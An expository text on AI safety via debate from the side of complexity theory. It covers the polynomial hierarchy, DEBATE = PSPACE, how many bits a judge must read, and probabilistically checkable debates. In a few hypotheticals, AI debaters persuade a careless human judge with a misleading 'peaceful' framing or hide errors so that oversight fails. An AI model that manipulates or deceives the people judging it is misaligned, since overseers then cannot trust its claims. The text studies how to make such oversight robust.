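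Suppose the company already knows that its program leaks. It now asks whether some patch of at most $n$ characters would fix the problem, so that the program still passes the company's tests and no $n$-bit input makes it leak within $n^2$ steps. Alice says that such a patch exists and Bob says that none does. If Alice writes down a patch $a$, the engineer can run the tests but cannot try all $2^n$ inputs, so the patch is not a certificate. Bob therefore gets a reply. He names an input $b$, and the judge runs the patched program on it. Let $V(x,a,b)=1$ if the patched program passes the tests and does not leak on $b$. Alice can force a win exactly when

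$$\exists a\,\forall b\; V(x,a,b)=1.$$

The class $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ contains the questions of the form "is there an $a$ such that $V(x, a, b)$ accepts for every $b$?", where $V$ runs in polynomial time and $a$ and $b$ have length polynomial in the length of the input $x$. Many design questions have this form, such as "is there a plan with no flaw?"

The class grew out of the question of whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer were interested in this question in 1972, as Fortnow recounts in *Beyond NP* (2005), a history of Stockmeyer's work. In a debate, Alice can write down a shorter formula, and Bob can reply with an assignment of truth values on which the two formulas disagree. Meyer and Stockmeyer instead let whoever checks the shorter formula consult an oracle for NP, which reports whether any such assignment exists. Bob replaces that oracle,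 and this works only if he finds a disagreement whenever there is one.

At the end of a debate about patches, the engineer has seen one patch tested on one input. If Bob's input makes the patched program leak, the engineer knows only that this patch is bad, but rules that every patch is bad. If the input is harmless, the engineer rules that the patch survives all inputs. Both rulings depend on both debaters playing optimally, whereas a "yes" in the leak protocol came with proof.

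#### Why speaking order matters

Suppose Bob has to name his input before Alice names her patch. Alice can then write a patch that rejects this one input and leaves the rest of the program alone. As long as the company's tests do not use that input, she wins, even if the program is beyond repair. The debate now decides whether

$$\forall b\,\exists a\; V(x,a,b)=1,$$

meaning that every attack has a defence. The company wanted to know whether one defence works against every attack. A patch that works against everything also works against whichever input Bob names, so the original statement implies the new one. The converse fails even when each debater writes a single bit and Alice wins if the bits differ: she wins if she writes second and loses if she writes first.

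The second speaker's advantage is being able to adapt. Alice could cancel it by writing down her whole strategy at the start, as a rule that gives her reply to every $b$. A list of $2^n$ replies is too long for the judge to read, but a compact rule might exist. Finding a good reply to a given $b$ is a search for an NP certificate, so if circuits of polynomial size could solve satisfiability, Alice could always write down a circuit $C$ that computes her replies. Then

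$$\forall b\,\exists a\; V(x,a,b)=1 \iff \exists C\,\forall b\; V(x,C(b),b)=1,$$

and any question that Alice can win by speaking second would be one that she can win by speaking first. This is the idea behind the Karp–Lipton theorem, and most theorists take it as evidence that such circuits do not exist. Sudan and Quinonez (2007), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, prove a version of the theorem in lecture notes that define the complexity classes themselves as debates between an Alice and a Bob.

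### The polynomial hierarchy

With $k$ statements, beginning with Alice, a debate decides a question of the form

$$x\in L \iff \exists y_1\,\forall y_2\,\exists y_3\cdots Q_k y_k\; V(x,y_1,\dots,y_k)=1,$$

where $Q_k$ is $\exists$ if $k$ is odd and $\forall$ if $k$ is even. These questions form the class $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$. If Bob begins, the quantifiers start with $\forall$ and the class is $\Pi_k\mathrm{P}$. The *polynomial hierarchy*, PH, is the union of all these classes over every fixed $k$.

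| Statements | Alice can force a win if | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $V(x)=1$ | P | Does the program leak on this input? |
| 1 | $\exists a\,V(x,a)=1$ | NP | Does it leak on any input? |
| 2 | $\exists a\,\forall b\,V(x,a,b)=1$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | Is there a patch after which it never leaks? |
| 3 | $\exists a\,\forall b\,\exists c\,V(x,a,b,c)=1$ | $\Sigma_3\mathrm{P}$ | Can the first player force a win by their second move? |
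| polynomially many | $\exists y_1\,\forall y_2\cdots V(x,y_1,\dots)=1$ | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in a game with a polynomial limit on moves? |

Two statements in a row by the same debater count as one, because the debater could have written them together. Adding a turn never reduces the set of questions a debate can decide, because the judge can ignore that turn. So $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$ and $\Pi_k\mathrm{P}$ both lie inside $\Sigma_{k+1}\mathrm{P}$ and inside $\Pi_{k+1}\mathrm{P}$. The complement of a question in $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$ is in $\Pi_k\mathrm{P}$, just as the complement of a question in NP is in coNP.

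Nobody knows whether an additional turn ever helps. If NP = coNP, two turns could be reduced to one. After Alice names her patch $a$, the claim that no input makes it leak is a "for all" claim, so it would have a short certificate $c$. Alice could write $a$ and $c$ together, and the judge could check both without hearing from Bob. Repeating this step on the last two turns of a longer debate would reduce any debate with a fixed number of turns to a single certificate. Sudan and Quinonez give the general form of the argument, in which if $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}=\Pi_k\mathrm{P}$ for some $k \ge 1$, no debate with a fixed number of turns can decide more than $k$ turns can.

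Most theorists believe that this *collapse* does not happen at any level. This is a stronger claim than NP ≠ coNP and has less direct support. Proving that even one additional turn helps would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P and the judge can decide every problem in it without debaters.

### When both debaters write at once

If speaking order gives one debater an advantage, one remedy is to have both write at the same time. Irving and colleagues list this as a way to make debate symmetric, along with holding a second debate in the reverse order or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go.

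Complexity theorists had already defined a class for the version with one simultaneous round. Ran Canetti introduced it in 1996, and so, independently, did Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*. A language $L$ is in $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$ if there is a polynomial-time $V$ such that

$$x\in L \Rightarrow \exists a\,\forall b\; V(x,a,b)=1, \qquad x\notin L \Rightarrow \exists b\,\forall a\; V(x,a,b)=0.$$

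Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, describes $V$ as an enormous table with a row for each statement by Alice and a column for each statement by Bob. The answer is "yes" if some row contains only 1s and "no" if some column contains only 0s. A table cannot have both, because the row and column would share a cell that had to be both 1 and 0. But many tables have neither. For example, if each debater writes one bit and Alice wins when the bits differ, every row and every column contains both a 0 and a 1, so neither debater can be sure of winning. A question belongs to $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$ only if there is a $V$ for it that never produces such a table.

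The patch question probably fails this test. When no patch works, each patch may leak on a different input, and Bob has to write his input before he sees Alice's patch. More generally, $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$ probably does not contain all of $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$. A winning row or column wins in either speaking order, so $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$ lies inside both $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ and $\Pi_2\mathrm{P}$. If $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$ contained all of $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$, then $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ would equal $\Pi_2\mathrm{P}$ and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Simultaneous statements therefore seem to make short debates less powerful. They don't weaken long debates, because the judge can restore the turns by ignoring one of the two statements in each round.

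A single simultaneous round can still settle questions for which neither answer seems to have a certificate. One example is whether the smallest input that makes the program leak ends in a 1. Naming a leaking input is not enough, because a proof must also show that all smaller inputs are harmless. In the debate, Alice names a leaking input that ends in 1 and Bob names one that ends in 0. The judge tests both and rules for whoever named the smaller leaking input, or for Bob if neither leaks. If the program leaks, the debater who is right can always win by naming the smallest leaking input. If it never leaks, Bob always wins.

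Russell and Sundaram prove something similar for every question that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with an NP oracle. Each debater writes out all the oracle's answers, with a certificate for each "yes". The judge follows the algorithm to the first query on which the two lists differ and tests the certificate from the debater who answered "yes". If it passes, that debater wins, and otherwise the opponent does, so the default ruling applies to only one query. If the lists never differ, both lead to the same final answer, which is correct because the honest debater's list is correct. The class of questions that one simultaneous round can settle also contains MA, so a judge without randomness can settle everything that a coin-tossing judge can confirm from a certificate.

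Jin-Yi Cai's 2007 algorithm uses random choices and an NP oracle to decide any question in $\mathrm{S}_2\mathrm{P}$. It may reach its answer by eliminating every column, which shows that a winning row exists but does not identify it. Fortnow proved in 2025 that finding a winning row or column is as hard as any search problem in which a solution always exists and can be checked with the help of an NP oracle. A debater might therefore be able to work out that Alice is right without knowing what she should write.

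### Polynomially many turns: DEBATE = PSPACE

According to Irving and colleagues, debates with polynomially many turns can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes (DEBATE = PSPACE). The mathematics goes back to *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), which describes a hypothetical computer that can split into several copies in two ways. At an "exists" split it succeeds if at least one copy succeeds, and at a "for all" split it succeeds only if every copy does. *Alternation* proves that with polynomial time this computer can answer exactly the questions in PSPACE. A run of the computer becomes a debate if Alice picks one copy at each "exists" split and Bob picks one at each "for all" split.

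#### Polynomial memory is enough to decide any debate

Suppose the statements in a debate have $T$ bits in total, and each bit counts as a separate move. A computer can work out who has a winning strategy by trying every possible move recursively. When all $T$ bits are in place, it runs the judge. At any earlier position, it tries adding a 0, works out who wins from there, records the result and erases the rest of its work. It then reuses the same memory to try adding a 1. Alice has a winning strategy from the earlier position if she has one in at least one of these two cases when it is her move, or in both cases when it is Bob's.

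There can be $2^T$ complete debates, so the computation may take exponential time. But at any moment the computer stores only the current sequence of at most $T$ bits, one saved result for each position in it, and the memory the judge needs. This takes polynomial space, so a debate with polynomially many turns cannot decide a question outside PSPACE.

#### Debaters can settle any computation in polynomial memory

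For the other direction, suppose a computer's complete state, including its position in the program, fits into $s$ bits. The computer then has at most $2^s$ states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a computation that ends must end within $2^s$ steps. We can assume that the computer clears its memory before accepting, so that there is only one accepting state, and that it stays in its final state once it finishes.

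Alice claims that the computer goes from its starting state $C$ to the accepting state $D$ in $2^s$ steps. The judge cannot run the computation, so Alice has to name the computer's state $M$ at the midpoint. Her claim now has two halves, from $C$ to $M$ and from $M$ to $D$, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then names the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after $s$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

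If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the true midpoint every time. Both halves are then true, so the last step passes the check whichever halves Bob picks. If her claim is false, no midpoint can make both halves true, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can therefore pick a false half every time, and the last step fails the check.

In an example with eight steps, the computer's memory holds a two-digit number, and each step multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 1, the true sequence is 4, 13, 40, 21, 64, 93, 80, 41. Alice says that the memory ends up holding 47.

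- She correctly gives the value after four steps as 21. Getting from 21 to 47 in four more steps is then impossible, so Bob picks the second half.
- She gives the value after six steps as 27. Two steps from 27 do lead to 47, but two steps from 21 do not lead to 27, so Bob picks steps five and six.
- She correctly gives the value after five steps as 64. Bob picks the step from 64 to 27.

The judge calculates $3\times 64+1=193$, keeps the last two digits, 93, and rules against Alice. She could choose where to put the error but could not remove it. A computation of $2^{20}$ steps, a little over a million, takes 20 halvings, and one of $2^{300}$ steps takes 300.

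Alice writes $s$ bits in each of the $s$ rounds, so the debate is about $s^2$ bits long. A computer with a thousand bits of memory might run for $2^{1000}$ steps, yet the debaters can settle what it does with a debate of about a million bits. This matches the theorem of Chandra and colleagues that the time a splitting computer needs and the memory an ordinary one needs differ by at most a squaring.

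#### The same proof as a formula

The 2018 proof uses *quantified Boolean formulas*, logical formulas in which every variable is bound by "there exists" or "for all". Goldberg (2022), in *PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, presents them as a game in which two players, ∃ and ∀, take turns setting the variables, and ∃ tries to make the formula true. Once every variable has a value, a polynomial-time judge can evaluate the formula.

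The halving debate translates into such a formula. Write $\mathrm{Reach}_t(C,D)$ for the claim that the computer gets from $C$ to $D$ in $t$ steps. The direct translation is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{2t}(C,D) \iff \exists M\;\big(\mathrm{Reach}_t(C,M)\wedge \mathrm{Reach}_t(M,D)\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The shorter claim appears twice on the right, so the formula doubles with each halving, and after 20 halvings it contains more than a million copies of the single-step check. Stockmeyer and Meyer avoided this by adding a "for all":

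$$\mathrm{Reach}_{2t}(C,D) \iff \exists M\;\forall (U,W)\in\{(C,M),(M,D)\}\;\; \mathrm{Reach}_t(U,W).$$

Now the shorter claim appears once, and each halving adds only a polynomial number of symbols. The "for all" represents Bob's choice of which half to dispute. Because Bob chooses, Alice doesn't have to write out both halves, so a debate of polynomial length can check an exponentially long computation.

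Every question in PSPACE can therefore be translated into whether some quantified formula is true. Deciding whether such a formula is true is itself in PSPACE, so this problem is *PSPACE-complete*. If it belonged to $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$ for some fixed $k$, all of PSPACE would too, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to that level. So if the hierarchy does not collapse, no fixed number of turns is enough for PSPACE.

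#### Counting, noise and very long games

Debaters can also halve a range of numbers instead of a stretch of time. To settle how many primes there are below $2^n$, Irving and colleagues have Alice state the count for the whole range and for each half. Suppose she says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She might then say that four are below 8, which is right, and three are from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half. She says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, then one among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15, and finally she has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. The judge does a few additions and tests whether one number is prime. For $n$-bit numbers this takes $n$ rounds, while the fastest direct algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

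Halving a simulation works only if the simulation has no randomness. If each step includes some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the end result is very improbable, and Bob will have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the designer fixes the random numbers as part of the question, but they expect real debaters to struggle to learn the resulting game, especially if the system is chaotic.

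The polynomial limit on turns also restricts what debate can decide. Two debaters can play a game of Go to settle whether the first player can force a win, provided that the game's length has a polynomial limit. Checkers, generalised to boards of any size, has no such limit, and a game may last exponentially many moves. Fortnow reports that deciding who wins this version of checkers is complete for EXP, the class of questions solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

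### Symmetry between yes and no

A computer that answers a question with polynomial memory can answer the opposite question by reversing its output. PSPACE is therefore closed under complement, meaning that if $L$ is in PSPACE, so is $\bar L$. P is also closed under complement, but nobody has proved that NP is.

Reversing the question in a debate swaps Alice's and Bob's roles, so every "there exists" becomes a "for all" and vice versa. Chandra and colleagues use this swap to show that adding an instruction that reverses an answer does not make their computer more powerful. With a fixed number of turns, the swap also changes who speaks first, which turns $\Sigma_k\mathrm{P}$ into $\Pi_k\mathrm{P}$, a possibly different class. With polynomially many turns, speaking order doesn't matter, because the designer can add a meaningless statement at the start. In the halving debate, for example, Bob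 could claim that the computer ends in a rejecting state and name the midpoints instead of Alice.

With enough turns, debate removes the asymmetry between a short "yes" and a long "no". The 200-terabyte proof about colouring the numbers up to 7,825 took two days of computation on 800 processor cores, which is something like $2^{58}$ instructions. If two debaters disagreed about the result of that computation, run as one long sequence, about sixty halvings would reduce their dispute to one instruction. Each midpoint would be a full copy of the computer's memory, so the statements would be long, but nobody would have to read the 200 terabytes.

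The judge would not have checked the proof either. If the disputed instruction is correct, the judge has confirmed only that one instruction out of $2^{58}$. A wrong instruction refutes one debater's account of the computation, but that debater may have made a slip while defending the right answer. "Yes" and "no" rulings have the same standing in a long debate because both depend on optimal play, including Bob's ability to tell which half is false.

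### What the theorem shows about the judge

Without the assumption of optimal play, a judge who uses no randomness can verify "yes" answers only for problems in NP. Suppose the judge never accepts a false "yes", whatever anyone writes, and can be convinced of every true "yes" by some exchange. The transcript of that exchange is then a certificate. This is why Irving and colleagues contrast PSPACE for debate with NP for direct judging. With randomness, a single untrusted prover can convince the judge of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, and has almost no chance with a false one, by the theorem IP = PSPACE.

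In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects to how the theorem requires a human judge to behave. In the halving debate, the judge never asks whether Alice's midpoint is plausible and accepts everything that Bob leaves undisputed. Demski finds it strange to treat claims about huge computations as true until someone disproves them. A more natural judge would weigh each claim on its merits, without assuming that a debater could justify it. Demski argues that this "just gets us NP", because the judge then has to do the work of checking the opening answer.

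Demski doubts that one statement reaches even NP when the judge is a real person. Someone might ask an AI system for the shortest route through a list of cities, then approve any route it describes as "peaceful" without checking the distance. With a judge like that, the best opening statement is the most persuasive one, which may have little to do with the truth. Further turns would be used to expose the manipulation, so "the pspace capabilities of debate are eaten up by error correction", as Demski puts it.

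Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that one statement falls short of NP only because the judge has to pick a winner. If the judge may say "I don't know", with no reward for anyone or an equal split, one statement should again be as good as an oracle for NP. If the judge checks certificates reliably, every "yes" can then be trusted. But an oracle also answers "no", and a judge who abstains whenever Alice shows no certificate never does. To answer "no", the judge needs the default ruling. Abstaining also doesn't help the traveller, who feels no doubt about the peaceful route. Shah accepted that point after Demski gave the example, and proposed that the judge never accept an argument without first asking for the best objection to it. But the objection adds a second turn, and the judge has to trust that it really is the best one, which Demski pointed out a human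 cannot verify.

They also disagreed about true answers that nobody can support, such as what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Shah thought the winning answer should be that nobody can tell. If the opponent insists on fish, the honest debater challenges the opponent to make a better case, and under optimal play "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This applies the default ruling again, here in favour of the answer that nobody can tell.

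Another of Demski's examples shows a gap between the theorem and debate in ordinary language. One debater proves in small steps that 2 + 2 = 4. The other disputes none of the steps, but argues separately that 2 + 2 = 5, using an endless series of similar claims. Bob cannot do this in the halving debate, because the rules allow him to say only "first half" or "second half". People who argue freely can, so the judge needs a rule that forces each debater to answer the other's argument. Shah preferred such rules, and suggested exploring both arguments in parallel if one debater still steered the debate towards their own.

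By the end, Shah and Demski largely agreed about the theorem itself. Shah takes it as a guide to how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, and neither thinks it proves debate safe on messy questions. Demski's objection seems right about people but doesn't affect the mathematics. The theorem establishes that *some* polynomial-time judge suffices, and that judge follows an unusual rule without making mistakes. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model's judges are "limited but free of error".

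They also describe a way for debaters to argue over a claim of ignorance. Suppose the question is who wins a certain game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take too long to resolve. The two then play, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice's plea of ignorance stands. As with any default, a plea that survives may only mean that Bob missed a quick win. The company would notice if Alice pleaded ignorance on every question, but it might never notice the questions where Bob could have refuted her plea and didn't see how.

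## How little of a debate the judge must read

A long debate can be quick to judge. When Alice and Bob repeatedly halve a computation that uses a thousand bits of memory, they write about a million bits. The judge can decide after reading only about 3,000 of them: Bob's thousand choices, which identify the disputed step, and the contents of the memory before and after it. An error may be hard to find, but it is easy to check once someone has pointed to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how little the judge must read to check it, and their method reduces the total in this debate to 26 bits.

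### Counting the bits

Let $x$ be a question of $n$ bits and $f(x)$ its correct answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The *debate query complexity* of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number $\ell$ for which some debate meets two conditions:

- The judge uses no randomness and reads at most $\ell$ bits, choosing each one in the light of those already read.
- Whichever debater defends the correct answer can always win.

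The count includes every bit the judge reads, whether from the question or from the debate. The length of the debate does not count, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Since $f$ covers inputs of only one length, the protocol for 1,000-bit questions need not resemble the one for 1,001-bit questions.

### One gate out of a million

A *circuit* computes $f$ by passing the bits of the question through gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1. Its *size* is the number of gates, and any polynomial-time computation fits into a circuit of polynomial size. Suppose Alice argues that the circuit outputs 1. The *single-step check* then works as follows:

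1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if it is the output gate and Alice gave it the value 0. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the circuit really outputs 1, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob cannot defeat her by naming any gate. If it outputs 0 and she writes 1, her record must contain an error. Bob wins by naming the first gate, in the order of the computation, where the recorded output is wrong, because the inputs recorded for that gate are correct.

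Naming one gate takes $\log(\mathrm{size})$ bits, with logarithms to base 2, and the judge reads three more values, so

$$DQC(f)\le \log(\mathrm{size}(C))+3$$

for any circuit $C$ that computes $f$. Twenty bits can distinguish $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ gates, so a circuit of one million gates costs the judge 23 bits. A billion gates would cost 33.

Bob has to find a gate whose value does not follow from the values Alice wrote for its inputs. Suppose a circuit with three gates computes whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd. The gate $g_1$ outputs 1 if the first two bits differ, $g_2$ does the same for the last two, and $g_3$ outputs 1 if $g_1$ and $g_2$ differ. For the input 1001 the correct values are 1, 1 and 0, so the number is even. Alice says it is odd and writes 1, 0 and 1. Bob names $g_2$, and the judge rules against Alice because she gave the gate the value 0 although its inputs,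 0 and 1, differ. Bob would have lost if he had named $g_3$, because Alice's value for it, though also wrong, follows correctly from what she wrote for $g_1$ and $g_2$.

If Bob names a correct gate, the judge rules for Alice. As in the halving debate, the judge checks only one step and relies on Bob to name a faulty step if there is one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, but in other work on debate that name refers to the different mechanism of questioning separate copies of a debater.

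#### Walking down the circuit

Alice can also avoid writing out the whole computation. Suppose the circuit consists of AND and OR gates, with any negations applied directly to the bits of the question. The debaters start at the output, which Alice says is 1. For an OR gate to output 1, at least one input must be 1, so Alice chooses which one to defend. For an AND gate to output 1, both inputs must be 1, so Bob chooses the one he thinks is 0. They continue until they reach a bit of the question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the choice made at each gate and then that bit, so $DQC(f)\le \mathrm{depth}(C)+1$, where the *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path through the circuit. The idea comes from a communication game invented by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson.

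For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, this walk could require the judge to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the single-step check. The walk can never save the judge more than two bits, because a circuit of depth $d$ with one output needs fewer than $2^d$ gates. However, the debaters write only $d$ bits in the walk, while the single-step check requires Alice to write a value for every gate.

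### Why the judge cannot read much less

A judge who reads $\ell$ bits has one possible place to look first, two to look second (depending on the first bit), four to look third, and so on, for a total of at most $2^\ell-1$ places. If $f$ depends on all $n$ bits of the question, those places must include all $n$ bits, because a bit that the judge could never read cannot affect the ruling. So $\ell$ must be at least $\log n$.

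The two bounds are close for the question of whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s. The judge must read at least 20 bits, and 23 are enough because a circuit of 999,999 gates can compute the answer.

Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much it must read. Suppose two questions differ only in bit $i$ but have opposite answers. Alice argues as she would if the question were the one whose answer is "yes", and Bob argues as he would if it were the one whose answer is "no". The resulting debate could occur on either question, with an honest debater defending the correct answer each time. The judge can't tell from the debate which question is the real one, so it has to look at bit $i$.

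A judge who reads fewer than $\log n-3$ bits has fewer than $n/8$ places to look. For at least seven eighths of the positions $i$, this judge never sees the bit that matters and must get one question in the pair wrong, so its error rate over all the pairs is at least 7/16. A randomised judge with the same limit chooses at random among such judges and does no better on average, so it cannot keep its error below one third on every question. For the million bits, randomness could therefore reduce the minimum from 20 to 17 at best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a randomised judge needs $q$ bits, a judge without randomness needs at most about $q+\log N+10$, where $N$ is the combined length of the question and the debate.

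### Making the debaters do the judge's work

The main theorem describes every question that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$:

$$\mathrm{PSPACE/poly}=\{f : DQC(f)\le O(\log n)\}.$$

The "/poly" means the algorithm receives *advice*, an extra string of polynomial length. The advice may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself, and it need not be computable. The theorem includes advice because debate query complexity allows an unrelated protocol for each question length. PSPACE is contained in PSPACE/poly, since an algorithm can ignore its advice.

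A debate of polynomial length settles any question in PSPACE/poly. Its judge runs in polynomial time and so corresponds to a circuit with some polynomial number $m$ of gates. The circuit takes the question and the debate as inputs and has any advice built in. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, ending with a ruling in her favour, and Bob names one gate. A new judge checks that gate by reading only $\log m+3$ bits, which is $c\log n+3$ if $m=n^c$.

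In the thousand-bit halving debate, the old judge stores the memory at the start and end of the disputed stretch, and replaces one of them with Alice's midpoint in each round. That takes about three gates per bit for 2,000 bits in each of 1,000 rounds, or about six million gates. Checking the last step adds relatively few. Bob can name one of these gates in 23 bits, and the three values bring the total to 26. Applying the same trick to the new judge would not reduce this total further, because that judge's circuit must be able to look up any of the six million values.

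For the converse, suppose a judge reads $a\log n$ bits. This judge could look in fewer than $n^a$ places, and the debaters can leave out any round that contains none of them. A statement that the judge ignores may still affect what the debaters say next, but the honest debater can imagine that the opponent said "0" in the missing round and carry on from there. This works because the honest strategy wins against every opponent, including one who did say "0". The debate therefore shrinks to polynomial length. The advice can be a table, also of polynomial length, that lists where the judge looks after each possible sequence of bits and how the judge rules at the end. A polynomial-time judge with that table can decide the debate, which places the question in PSPACE/poly.

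Because $O(\log n)$ allows a different multiple of $\log n$ for each problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that a million-bit question requires only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. There are $2^{2^{60}}$ yes-or-no questions about just the first 60 of the million bits, far more than there are ways to judge a debate by reading 50 bits. Some of these questions must therefore need more than 50, though 50 or 60 bits is still very little to read. They still belong to the class, because a table of all $2^{60}$ answers has roughly $n^3$ entries and fits into the advice.

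### Query bounds and circuit size

The single-step check turns a small circuit into a debate in which the judge reads few bits, so proving that a function has no such debate would also prove that it has no small circuit. If the judge had to read at least $\log n+6$ bits for some function in NP, every circuit for that function would have at least $8n$ gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed this out in February 2026, when such a result would have been a breakthrough. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) lists the best lower bounds for specific functions at the time as about $5n$ for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates and $3.1n$ for circuits that allow every kind of two-input gate.

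On 25 November 2026 Daniel Weis beat both records by proving a *superlinear* bound, one that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of $n$, for an explicit problem in the class P. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) derives the bound again and extends it to particular encodings of satisfiability. A query bound of $\log n$ plus a constant would therefore no longer set a record for circuits, because the added term would have to grow with $n$.

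Weis's result doesn't show that any function in P needs $\log n+6$ bits, because a function without small circuits may still have a debate in which the judge reads few bits. Satisfiability probably has no polynomial-size circuits, yet Alice can write down an assignment, and the circuit that checks it need not be much larger than the formula.

### Checking a few places at random

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves a theorem that at first seems to contradict the $\log n$ bound. Its judge tosses $O(\log n)$ coins to choose which bits of the debate to read, and can settle every question in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits, however large $n$ is. An honest Alice always wins if the answer is "yes", and an honest Bob wins with at least some fixed probability if it is "no". The judge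 can raise that probability by repeating the check.

The two results are consistent because they count different things. Condon and colleagues count only the bits of the debate that the judge reads, not the bits of the question. Their judge could find out whether a million-bit question contains an odd number of 1s by reading the whole question and ignoring the debate, and the count would be zero. The proof of the $\log n$ bound concerns the bits of the question, which this count leaves out.

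In the single-step check, most of what the judge reads is the address of a gate, which Bob supplies. In the 1995 protocol, the judge gets the address from coin tosses instead. Without coin tosses, a judge who reads a fixed number of debate bits can decide only the questions in P.

If Alice's list of a million gate values contains one faulty gate, checking a gate at random has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it. Condon and colleagues therefore worked in two stages to design a debate in which cheating leaves traces in many places.

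In the first stage, the judge reads a few whole rounds. The debaters take turns setting the $n$ variables of a quantified formula, and a dishonest debater might later misreport an earlier choice. So in every round a debater writes out a tree containing each line of play that the opponent has legitimately raised so far, with a reply to each. An honest debater never changes a reply, so their tree only grows. At the end, the judge compares the last two trees, which have exactly one path in common. If that path sets all the variables, the judge evaluates the formula. If it stops early, one of the debaters has stalled. The judge then picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random, together with Bob's round before it, and checks that both trees fit the final ones. If both fit, Alice loses when her earlier tree left out Bob's latest choice on the path those two earlier trees share, and otherwise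 Bob loses.

A stalling Alice can pass this test in at most $n-1$ rounds, because each round she passes must lengthen the path. In a debate of $g$ rounds, she escapes detection with probability at most $2(n-1)/(g-3)$. For 100 variables and 4,003 rounds, this bound is just under 5 per cent.

The second stage reduces what the judge reads from whole rounds to single bits. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, in which changing one bit of a message changes a large share of its encoding. Alice then adds a proof that the judge of the first stage would have ruled for her. The *PCP theorem* from the early 1990s lets her write this proof so that a check of a few randomly chosen bits rejects a false claim with at least some fixed probability.

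Coding makes debates longer, and the earlier method roughly squares their length because each debater repeats all previous moves on every turn. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes this problem and instead uses codes designed for two-way conversation over a noisy line. If the original judge's circuit has $s$ gates, the new debate is only slightly longer than $s$ bits, and the judge tosses $\log s$ coins plus a much smaller number. The number of coins is nearly the length of the pointer in the single-step check.

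Condon and colleagues also describe a judge who may answer "I don't know". The debaters hold one debate on the question and another on its opposite, and the judge names a winner only if one of the two debates rules out the other side. If an honest debater defends the correct answer, this judge never names the wrong winner and decides at least half the time. Their later paper, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, replaces Bob with a player who makes random moves and shows that the judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits.

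All these judges can jump to any place in the debate. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz consider a judge who has to read it in order. They find that randomness gives no significant advantage if only the judge's time is limited, but it appears to matter a great deal if the judge also has only about $\log n$ bits of memory. Such a judge can settle all the questions in PSPACE with random coins, but only those in P without them.

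### What the debaters have to compute

Debate query complexity measures how much the judge must read, but not how much the debaters must compute. The debaters' work is manageable when both can evaluate the circuit, because Bob can evaluate it himself and name the first gate where Alice's value differs from his. The last part of a PSPACE debate is also manageable, because the judge's circuit has polynomial size. The halving that comes before it is the difficult part. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) criticise the original debate framework for assuming that the honest debater can simulate a computation with exponentially many steps.

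A debater can also fail in a single-step check if the record is too long to go through. Suppose Alice writes out $10^{15}$ gate values, one of which does not follow from its inputs, and Bob has time to check $10^{12}$ of them. Unless he has some idea where to look, his chance of finding the fault is one in a thousand. If he doesn't find it, he has to guess where it is, and the judge will almost certainly read 53 bits, find nothing wrong and rule for Alice.

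## Human judgement as a black box: one debater or two

The judges so far have ended each debate by running a short program. For many questions about AI systems, there is no such program to run, because the answer depends on what a person would say. Suppose a company's AI system has a fixed reply to each of $2^{30}$ possible customer requests, just over a billion. A human reviewer who read reply number $i$ would call it either acceptable or harmful. Alice says at least one reply is harmful, and Bob says none is.

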